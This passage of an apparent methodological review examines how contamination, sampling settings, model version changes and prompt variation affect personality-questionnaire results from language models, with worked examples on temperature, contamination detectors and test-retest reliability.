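The rebuilt items give little support to Han and colleagues' conclusion that the PVQ-40, like the BFI-44, is strongly contaminated. The models' average similarity on the PVQ-40 was 0.37, below the 0.41 for the definitions, and no model's rebuilt items were rated above 2.77. The models did fill in 57 per cent of its keywords, compared with 31 to 35 per cent on the other questionnaires, but the rest of a portrait often makes the missing word easy to guess. Given the invented portrait "Good food and long holidays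 matter to her. She likes to [MASK] herself", most English speakers would guess "enjoy" or "spoil".

Measuring how often a model correctly guesses a masked keyword in an item it has never seen would require new items. Han and colleagues instead took the tenth percentile of the 21 models' success rates as a reference point for low contamination (0.41 on the PVQ-40 and 0.16 on the BFI-44), a choice they call heuristic. If all 21 models had seen the questionnaire, this reference point would reflect contamination too.

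GPT-5's 84 per cent on the BFI-44 is still hard to explain without memory, because many adjectives could complete "I see myself as someone who is".

### Refusals and the Llama models

Han and colleagues found less contamination in the Llama models than in GPT-5, Claude and GLM. Part of the difference comes from refusals. They asked each model to rebuild each of the 44 BFI-44 items three times. Llama 3.1 405B refused 97.7 per cent of these 132 requests, so its similarity score is based on three answers. The highest similarity in the study, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MFQ, is also based on three answers.

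A refusal can mean that a model has no memory of the item, or that its developer trained it not to reproduce published text. The results on the BFI-44 suggest that both happen.

| BFI-44 | Refused to rebuild items | Keywords correct | Error in scoring options | Error in hitting targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.4% | 84% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.2% | 21% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
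| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.7% | 23% | 2.25 | 0.53 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost every request to write out an item, but it supplied nearly three quarters of the keywords. Llama 3.1 405B supplied less than a quarter, so it has probably memorized less of the wording.

Llama 3.1 405B's scoring error of 2.25 can't be explained by ignorance of the scoring key, because guessing would be expected to give an error of 1.6. The error is close to the 2.4 that would result from reversing the whole key. But the model also hit target scores far better than chance, which it could hardly have done without distinguishing which answers earn which points. I'm inclined to blame the format of its answers, but only the individual responses could show whether that is right.

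### Understanding is enough for the scoring tasks

The near-perfect results on the three scoring tasks may show little more than reading comprehension, even though they look like the strongest evidence of contamination. The wording of an item usually makes clear what it measures, and the prompts name the dimension and include an instruction to apply reverse scoring where the item needs it.

Qwen3-14B, for example, rebuilt items that were less similar to the originals than generic definitions are (0.28 against 0.32), and it filled in only 21 per cent of the keywords. Yet it scored every answer option correctly and almost always hit the target. In the published BFI-44 results for all 21 models, the correlation between keywords recovered and error in hitting targets is about −0.33. Memory of the wording would therefore account for about a ninth of the variation in error between models, and with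 so few models even that could be chance.

Some of the larger errors also look as if the models failed to account for reverse-scored items. On a five-point questionnaire with a third of its items reverse-scored, a model that made only this mistake would miss its targets by 0.89 points on average. Llama 3.1 70B missed by 0.87 on the BFI-44.

Han and colleagues did not include newly written items, although the whole study cost only about 50 dollars in fees. Such items would have separated memory from comprehension. If a model scored them as accurately as the published ones, memory would not be needed to explain its accuracy on the published ones.

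They also never gave the models the questionnaires in the ordinary way. A model that can fake a score of 5 on request might not do so unprompted, and they leave it to future research whether models use what they know about a questionnaire when they answer it.

### Searching the training data

The five tasks test for contamination through a model's behaviour. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, recommends checking the training data directly when the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Within seconds, it finds the passages in the full training data that match a model's answer word for word.

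Researchers can also start from the test item and search for it in the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses infini-gram, an index that counts how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus. The count is a minimum, because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break. The index for OLMo 2 also leaves out a short final stage of pretraining. Researchers therefore need a further check before concluding from a count of zero that the text was absent.

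Questionnaires are hard to search for because their items are short. That study used sentences of 10 to 16 words, long enough to identify a particular book. "Make friends easily" has three words, and most pages that contain it are probably unrelated to personality tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for shared runs of 13 tokens, which would miss an item this short. A better search would look for several consecutive items, or for an item next to its scoring instructions.

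These searches miss paraphrases too, and *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrases can still inflate scores. When a model's training data is secret, searching the web is a poor substitute. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared web searches with tests of the models' behaviour on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. On science and technology questions, the behavioural tests pointed to memorisation about 38 percentage points more often.

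### Testing whether the wording is familiar

The probabilities a model assigns to a question's words can also indicate whether it has memorised the question. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *LogProber*, feed a question to a model and record the probability it assigns to each token. An unfamiliar question contains somewhat improbable tokens every few words, while a memorised one contains few after the first words have identified the text. LogProber summarises this pattern as a score, with values below 1 suggesting contamination.

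They tried it on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, using an early Llama model. The famous original puzzles scored −0.40 on average, and new versions written after the model's training scored 2.64.

LogProber examines the question rather than the answer, because a confident model can answer consistently even if it has not seen the question before. Some other detectors treat nearly identical answers over many runs as a sign of contamination. On MMLU, one of them flagged questions whether or not Yax and colleagues had trained the model on them. Similarly, a strongly agreeable model would answer a personality questionnaire the same way every time, even if it remembered none of the items.

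In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of LogProber on a much larger body of psychological material. Centaur is a Llama 3.1 70B model further trained to predict people's choices in experiments. Its training set, Psych-101, contains transcripts of 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants. Binz and colleagues checked each experiment's text up to the first human choice and found no evidence of contamination.

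The earlier version fits a curve to the accumulated log-probability of the text:

*f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))*

A large B means that the total surprise levels off quickly, and Binz and colleagues set the threshold for possible contamination at log B ≥ 1. If x counts tokens and the logarithm is natural, this threshold is very high. At log B = 1, about 93 per cent of the total surprise comes from the first token. A text whose total surprise had almost stopped growing after 30 tokens would have a B of about 0.1 and would not be flagged, even if the model had memorised the remaining several hundred.

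The authors also transcribed the experiments themselves, following the original instructions closely but simplifying some of them. Llama could not have memorised these newly written sentences, but its training data could still have included descriptions of the experiments and their typical results, which a test of familiar wording would not reveal. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test LogProber on questions that only resemble the training text.

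### When a detector finds nothing

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that a detector can find nothing either because a test is clean or because the detector is too weak. For a detector that averages a score over items, they give an approximate formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that it will detect four times in five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

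*smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)*

Here m is the number of items. The detector's strength, e, is the gap between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen items.

With the 44 items of the BFI-44 and a strength of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 0.75, so the detector would often miss a model that had seen half the questionnaire. With a strength below about 0.37, it would often miss a model that had seen all of it. These figures are a rough guide, because the formula misjudged the number of items needed in all nine cases that passed the paper's validity checks.

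Running the detector again on the same items doesn't help much, because m is the number of independent items and repeated answers don't increase it. Estimating e requires comparable unseen items, which for a questionnaire means writing new ones.

The Lithuanian workplace survey audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, shows how such a result can look stronger than it is. It tested whether 37 models could recall items in the published Lithuanian wording when given either the item's number or the item before it. The best model produced a close match 4.7 per cent of the time, and 22 models never did. Recall was unrelated to how closely a model's simulated respondents resembled real ones (a rank correlation of −0.04).

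The low recall rates make it unlikely that the models were copying the Lithuanian items. The correlation adds very little, because recall hardly varied. The reported percentages fit three successes in 64 attempts for the best model and two for each of the next five. One model also wrote what looked like items from a questionnaire's English original when asked to recall the Lithuanian ones.

### From knowing a test to answering differently

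*Excess Separability* describes Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation, where a model has stored an item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. Detectors test only for memorisation. To measure exploitation, researchers have to control what a model sees in training and then compare its answers.

Yax and colleagues gave the Llama model further training on 52,000 ordinary instructions, with each of the seven new Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles mixed in 30 times. When the model learned to predict both question and answer, its accuracy became very high and LogProber detected the contamination. When it learned only the questions, LogProber still detected the contamination, but accuracy did not improve. When it learned only to produce the answers, accuracy rose but LogProber did not detect the contamination.

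This experiment is the closest to the problem of contaminated questionnaires, and it suggests that the form of exposure matters. A web page that lists the BFI-44 statements without anyone's answers resembles the question-only training and might leave a model's scores unchanged. A page with a scoring key or average responses gives the model more to use. The comparison is loose, though, because personality items have no right answers.

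Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ran a larger experiment with 2,048 small coding tasks. Each task had four options, and the correct one depended on a private fact that the model could not work out. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then gave both copies all the tasks. Each task was therefore answered by one copy that had seen its fact and one that had not. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages, from close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

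The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when the structure of the code changed (2.8 to 5.6), so paraphrasing may not remove contamination. But the size of these effects is a poor guide to ordinary training, because the model saw each fact 64 times and could beat chance only by memory.

The effect of exposure can also fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers during pretraining and found that the benefit shrank as training continued. After much more training, the benefit was still statistically significant for questions repeated 144 times and for the least repeated questions, but not for those in between. The paper attributes this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

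Removing contaminated items sometimes changes almost nothing. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compared models trained on differently selected text and removed 161 of 36,934 benchmark items because they overlapped with one of the corpora. One model's advantage over its control rose from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points, but a large change was hardly possible with so few items removed.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have added a personality questionnaire to a model's training, or removed one, and measured the change in its scores. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used similar materials, training a model on people's answers to 30 items from the International Personality Item Pool and testing it on 20 others and a separate inventory. But it aimed to simulate human respondents and did not compare scores on the same items with and without exposure to them.

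Singh's design would suit a questionnaire. Researchers could write 80 new personality statements, then train one copy of an open model on 40 of them with typical answers and another copy on the other 40, also with typical answers. They would then give both copies all 80 statements in the usual way. For each statement, the difference between the two copies' answers would estimate the effect of memorizing it. Researchers could also train further copies on the statements alone, or on the statements with a scoring key, to show which kind of exposure changes the score.

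## Controlling how answers are drawn: classic survey studies in which the model hardly varied

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still control how the software draws its answers. An early study shows that these answers sometimes hardly vary. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested whether a model could replace the participants in psychology studies. They used Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 published studies with thousands of people. They gave 14 of those studies to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and left out the other 14 because they relied on pictures, handwriting, comparisons between countries or other features unsuited to a text-only model.

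The model took each study about 1,000 times. Every run was a new request, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, stayed at its default of 1.0. Park and colleagues had registered their analysis plan in advance and expected the answers to vary, as people's do. But in six of the 14 studies, the model gave practically the same answer to a central question in every run, so the researchers could not carry out the planned analysis.

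They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treated questions of taste, politics and morality as if they had one right answer. They count an answer as "correct" if the model gave it in at least 99 per cent of runs, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Nine answers across the six studies met this threshold. The table shows eight of them, with the share of people in Many Labs 2 who gave the same answer.

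| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as conservative | 23% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five is impermissible | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial | 54% | 99.7% | 92% |
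| Would travel for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| A chairman deserves "a lot of blame" for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 94% |

Park and colleagues could analyse eight studies. The model reproduced the original finding in three of them, and Many Labs 2 had reproduced it in four. That is a difference of only one study, though they treat it as a reason not to generalise from models to people. The effect sizes are more informative. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, and the standardised effect size was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for the model. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the answers, so a model whose answers hardly vary can produce a very large effect.

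### Memory, preference or post-training

The temperature setting alone can't explain the uniform answers. At the same setting, the same model's answers split 36 to 64 on whether it is permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

Park and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the training text, the later training on people's preferences (post-training), and changes OpenAI made to the inputs or outputs. They had no access to the model's internals and don't choose among these causes.

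Some of these answers are hard to explain as memory of the published results. In the original discount study, 68 per cent of people would travel for the discount on the cheap item but only 29 per cent for the one on the expensive item. The study is famous for this difference, but the model did not show it. In the original kiss study, 35 per cent chose the kiss when both prizes were certain and 70 per cent when each had a 1 per cent chance. The model chose the kiss every time in both versions. It could still have learned one particular answer to each question from its training text.

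Reversing the order of the options is more informative. Park and colleagues counted an answer as robust if at least 90 per cent of runs still gave it, and six of the nine passed. The political answer flipped from 99.6 per cent "strongly conservative" to 99.3 per cent "strongly liberal". The answer missing from the table, that the chairman deserves "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect, fell from 99.2 to 3.5 per cent, and almost all the other runs gave "no praise". In both cases the model nearly always picked the last of seven options, whichever way the scale ran. A remembered answer or a preference would normally have stayed with the same wording when the order changed.

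The six robust answers are better candidates for a real tendency. One of them also held when the persona changed. All 982 runs still called pushing the man impermissible when the prompt described a randomly chosen person, such as a 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. Post-training may have produced such a tendency, so the answers could reflect both a strong preference and post-training.

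Lin's review, discussed earlier, also describes post-training that pushes a model towards agreeable, socially desirable answers and so makes them vary less. To distinguish this effect from memory, a researcher could give both the published questions and new ones of the same kind to a model before and after post-training. Post-training would probably reduce the variation in answers to both sets, whereas memory of the published questions should reduce it only for that set.

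Later models' answers also vary little, though the evidence is indirect. Park and colleagues mention a test in which GPT-4 used male pronouns for software engineers 98 per cent of the time, although 22 per cent of software engineers are women. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites 2024 research in which models' answers varied less than people's. Neither finding shows that a 2026 model would give the nine answers above. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which text-davinci-003 did not do by default, and this may make their answers more or less varied.

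### How the software draws an answer

A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zₖ / T)*

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1, the probabilities are the model's own. At any other temperature, the software in effect raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A low temperature therefore favours the leading option, and a high one evens the options out.

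Suppose three answers to a questionnaire item earn 5, 4 and 3 points, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Temperature | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4.96 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 4.45 | 0.74 |

The same model looks almost fixed at a temperature of 0.5 and quite changeable at 2. At 0.35, it would give the first answer more than 99 per cent of the time, which counts as a "correct answer" by Park and colleagues' definition. Temperature changes the average score as well as the spread, so two studies that used different temperatures may report different levels of extraversion for the same model.

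Because Park and colleagues used a temperature of 1, their counts estimate the model's own probabilities. When all 520 runs gave the same answer, the combined probability of all other answers was probably below 0.6 per cent.

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely options. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the software takes tokens from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to the chosen value, then uses the temperature to draw from those tokens. In the example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first two answers. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only the first, so the model would give it every time at any temperature. In software that applies the temperature first, a temperature of 2 would lower the first answer's share to 0.59, so a top-p of 0.8 would keep two answers.

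The seed is a number that starts the software's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, so the same probabilities lead to the same draws. Suppose the generator produces 0.90, and the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the three answers according to their probabilities, with the most probable first. Then 0.90 falls on the first answer at a temperature of 0.5, the second at 1 and the third at 2. Fixing the seed lets someone else repeat the draw, but it doesn't make the answer typical.

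### Temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, software takes the most probable token every time, because it can't divide by the temperature as usual. Many researchers choose this setting to get the same answer on every run.

It often works, but Lin warns that outputs can still differ between requests because of floating-point arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and silent model updates. Floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order can depend on how the provider's hardware divides up the work. If two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too, which matters more for a story about an inkblot than for a single-letter answer.

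An answer that repeats every time at temperature 0 may still misrepresent the model. A model that favours one answer by 51 to 49 will give the same answer there as one that favours it by 99 to 1. Most people use a model at its default settings, where both answers would appear, and Park and colleagues chose the default for this reason. A low temperature can also worsen some models' answers. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning tasks.

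### Changes nobody asked for

Keeping the settings fixed helps only if the model also stays the same. Lin describes a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which found that performance on several tests shifted substantially even though both versions had the same name.

In 2026, a model's name still didn't guarantee which model would answer. According to the change log for its Gemini programming interface, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, then withdrew it on 8 October and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A researcher who collected answers from September to late October could have tested two models under one name. Google announced the change, but a program that didn't check for it would have kept collecting answers as before.

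Lin advises against using chat websites and apps to measure reliability, because they usually don't let researchers choose an exact model version or set the temperature. They may also carry over memory from earlier chats or a user's custom instructions, so a new chat isn't always a fresh session. The Rorschach study described earlier used public chat interfaces at their default settings, so anyone repeating it would first need to check that memory and custom instructions were off.

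A programming interface avoids most of this, but stored replies can still distort the results. Providers often store their processing of a long prompt to save time, which is harmless because the model still generates a new answer. If the answer itself is stored, however, a hundred requests return the same draw a hundred times, which looks just like the "correct answer" effect. According to Lin, OpenAI and Anthropic had not built answer storage into their services when the paper was written, but researchers' own software or an intermediary service may do it. Lin suggests turning the feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is better where possible, because the identifier slightly changes the prompt's wording.

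Lin also recommends recording the exact model version, the date, the settings, the full prompts and the raw answers. If a provider later withdraws the model, other researchers can still reanalyse the answers. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, researchers can keep the model itself.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many current models don't let users control sampling. The restriction goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. A developer forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message stating that one of these models accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

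Google deprecated temperature, top-p and a related setting, top-k, in July 2026, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests with a non-default temperature or top-p, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers' models. OpenRouter, an intermediary service, ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

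For research, a service that returns an error is better than one that ignores the temperature setting without warning. In the second case, a researcher can ask for temperature 0, receive answers drawn at the default and unknowingly report the wrong method. One check is to send an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short story, twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at 1. If both sets vary equally, the setting probably had no effect.

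A study that depends on a particular temperature therefore can't include some of the most capable models. Researchers can still compare those models at their default settings over many fresh sessions, which at least resembles ordinary use. But the provider sets the amount of randomness and may change it.

### Reading the probabilities directly

With an open-weight model, researchers can give the model the question and read the probability of each option at the point where the answer should begin, without drawing any answers. In the earlier example, this gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in one step. Estimating the 0.80 from 1,000 draws would leave a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and an option with a probability of 0.0001 would probably never appear. For questions like Park and colleagues', the direct reading could distinguish a model whose most likely answer has a probability of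 99 per cent from one where it is 99.999 per cent.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, collected both generated answers and probabilities from six open-weight models. They used 30 versions of each prompt, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten formats. When an answer had several tokens, they calculated its perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)*

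Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. Lower values mean that the answer is more likely under the model.

Some differences in performance showed up in the models' probabilities but not in their answers. In one task, the models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters pointed to the wrong response, the models tended to give the right one a lower probability, even in cases they answered correctly. In another task, the models repeated lists of digits backwards. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate on lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but the correct answers had higher perplexity for the longest lists.

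This method is harder to apply when a model may begin with "I would choose" instead of an option letter. Suppose it gives the three letters probabilities of 0.40, 0.075 and 0.025, and other openings 0.50. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, but those figures ignore what the model would have answered in the other half of the runs. De Langis and colleagues cite evidence that probabilities and generated answers can diverge, so they collect both.

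The bigger problem is reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of an answer is

*P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)*

with the sum taken over every piece of reasoning the model might write. Nobody can list them all. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's reasoning leads to option A and 20 per cent to option B, and the model almost always gives the answer it has just argued for. A researcher who reads the probabilities after one piece of reasoning will see about 0.99 for A or 0.99 for B, and neither figure shows the 80–20 split. The only practical way to find it is to draw the reasoning many times. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of their experiments, partly because they needed probabilities at specific points in the answer.

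Researchers can't always skip the reasoning either. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that reasoning is always on for these models and that they reject requests to turn it off. They also reject prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the answer so that the next token has to be the choice. OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities for GPT-6 models while reasoning is on. Researchers may be able to turn reasoning off in an open-weight model, but they would then be measuring it in a form that most people never use.

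### Memory at every temperature

Fixed settings, a fixed model version and fresh sessions let another laboratory repeat a result and compare models fairly. These controls don't remove a model's memory of a test, because temperature acts on all the probabilities in the same way, whether or not they come from memory.

Suppose a model that had never seen an item would give its three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, and that memory of the published item raised the first to 0.80. At a temperature of 2, memory raises the probability of the first answer from 0.42 to 0.59, and at 0.5 from 0.62 to 0.96. A high temperature makes the effect look smaller, but it also flattens the model's real tendency. At temperature 0, the model gives the first answer with or without the memory, so the score doesn't reveal the contamination. If the first answer had been slightly less likely than the second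 before the model saw the item, temperature 0 would have turned a modest effect of memory into a complete change of answer.

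## Giving the same personality questionnaire many times

A fixed temperature lets another laboratory draw answers from the same probabilities, but one pass through a questionnaire gives only one sample of those answers. Repeating the questionnaire shows how much a model's scores vary. Researchers often report the result as test-retest reliability, though the term means something rather different for human test-takers.

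Psychologists usually measure test-retest reliability by giving a group of people the same questionnaire twice, weeks or months apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. Mood, tiredness and real changes in personality lower the correlation. People who remember their first answers may repeat them, which raises it, and on ability tests people often do better the second time because they have practised. None of this applies to a model that starts each session with no memory of the last one, and its tendencies can't drift as long as the provider doesn't change it. According to Lin, retesting such a model measures its response variance, the spread of its answers to the same input. A hundred runs in one afternoon measure this as well as a hundred spread over a year.

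*Beyond Persona Prompting* avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for this reason. When its simulated respondents answered twice, their scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average. The correlation is typically 0.65 to 0.85 when people retake short Big Five questionnaires. The similarity means little, because the correlation for simulated respondents depends on the sampling temperature.

### One questionnaire in 2,500 versions

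In an early study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023, later expanded) gave four models 2,500 versions of the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The versions combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two orders for the options. Each model took each version once at a temperature of 0, with the items in random order, so the spread in the scores comes mostly from the prompts.

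| Standard deviation of scores | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5's scores varied between prompts about half as much as scores vary between people, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is reliable for this model. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied between prompts about as much as scores vary between people. They still count it among the stable models because its results cluster in one region of the possible scores, which is a weak criterion for stability.

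Some of the spread in GPT-4 Turbo's scores may come from a few misread prompts. Huang and colleagues classed 5.6 per cent of its results as outliers. For GPT-3.5, nearly all the outliers came from Arabic or Chinese prompts with numbered options in descending order. If GPT-4 Turbo had read the scale backwards in 5.6 per cent of runs and otherwise always scored the same, its standard deviation for conscientiousness would be about 0.78, close to the observed 0.80. For openness it would be only 0.40, less than half the observed figure, so misreading can't explain all of the spread.

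GPT-3.5's average score under each choice (each language, for example) was usually within 0.15 points of its average under the alternatives. Only 7 of the 135 differences were larger, and most of those involved the wording of the items. The figures imply that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.44 points higher on extraversion with one set of paraphrases than with another, or about half a standard deviation of human scores.

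Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024, while OpenAI switched versions of the model. They compared the highest and lowest average for each trait with the overall average, and only one of the ten differences was statistically significant (4.37 against 4.20 for agreeableness). They take the other nine results to mean that the averages were equal, which a non-significant test can't show. The averages for each trait did stay within 0.3 points of one another for over four months, which is better evidence of stability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer a questionnaire consistently and still behave inconsistently elsewhere.

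### Seven models, five days apart

Earlier studies of repeated testing had not calculated a reliability coefficient with recognised standards. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) wanted one for *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, so they tested seven models twice, five days apart, on several questionnaires with 21 scales in all. GPT-3 took the questionnaires in December 2022, and the other six models took them in June 2024, after a reviewer asked for more models. The researchers prompted each model to pretend to be human.

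Their main coefficient was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which in simplified form is

*ICC = variance between targets / (variance between targets + variance between runs)*

The targets are the things the test is supposed to tell apart. In a human retest they are people, but Bodroža and colleagues examined one model at a time, so the targets were the items in a scale. The ICC is high if the model rates the same items high and the same items low on both occasions.

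Agreement was acceptable on 17 of the 21 scales for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but on only 6 for GPT-4 and 5 for Gemini. Most models answered the Big Five Inventory-2 fairly consistently, but were less consistent on the HEXACO-100, which measures six traits. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that models have to improvise on the HEXACO items because these describe specific experiences, such as cleaning an office. Memory could produce the same pattern if the training data contained more about the Big Five than about the HEXACO.

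A very consistent model can also get a low coefficient. The average scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the four altruism items imply that each model gave all four items the top rating in one run, and gave three items the top rating and one item the rating just below in the other. Their ICCs were about zero because the ratings hardly differed between items, so there was no pattern for the second run to reproduce.

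GPT-4's negative emotionality (another name for neuroticism) shows the opposite problem. The score was 2.33 on both occasions, but the answers to individual items agreed less often than chance would predict. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) also reports the same neuroticism score, 3.25, on several occasions despite different answers to the items.

Averages are often more consistent than single answers because random variation partly cancels out. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5 per cent of cases and correlated at 0.55. For 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' average answers correlated at 0.915.

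### Why studies disagree about stability

The choice of targets affects every such coefficient. Suppose a model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation between targets is 0.8, the ICC is 0.94, but if it is only 0.2, the ICC is 0.50, even though the scores vary just as much between runs.

This makes recent figures hard to compare. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, with 25 models as the targets. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an average ICC of 0.825, with personas played by GPT-5-mini as the targets. The comparison is fairer in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), where three models each simulated the same 340 survey respondents ten times. On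 two questions, the ICC was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, but about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Even in this comparison, a model that exaggerates the differences between respondents would get a higher ICC.

How stable a model seems also depends on which human variation it is compared with. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 varied less than people differ from one another, whereas *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models varied far more than individual people did when retested after a short time. Those people hardly changed, so both findings can be right.

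Changes to the prompt still matter for larger models. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million responses from 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. Reordering the questions alone could shift the scores considerably, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Huang and colleagues had found no significant effect of question order in GPT-3.5, but they tested for it in only 100 of their 2,500 versions.

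### Memory and tendency both repeat

A model that has memorised an answer to "Make friends easily" could give the item the top rating in 95 of 100 fresh sessions, and so could a model with a general tendency to sound outgoing. No reliability coefficient calculated from those answers can distinguish these models, so the researcher still needs new items.

Unstable answers are more informative. If a model gives an item the top rating in only 60 of 100 runs, it isn't reproducing one fixed answer, at least with that prompt and those settings. But memorization might still have raised the probability of that rating from 0.4 to 0.6. A model could also have memorized a test's typical results, which would keep its total score steady while its answers to single items varied. GPT-4's negative emotionality score had that pattern, but a memorized average is an unlikely explanation because its score of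 2.33 is well below the human average of 3.07. Unstable answers don't rule out a tendency either, since a model can lean towards sociable answers without giving one every time.

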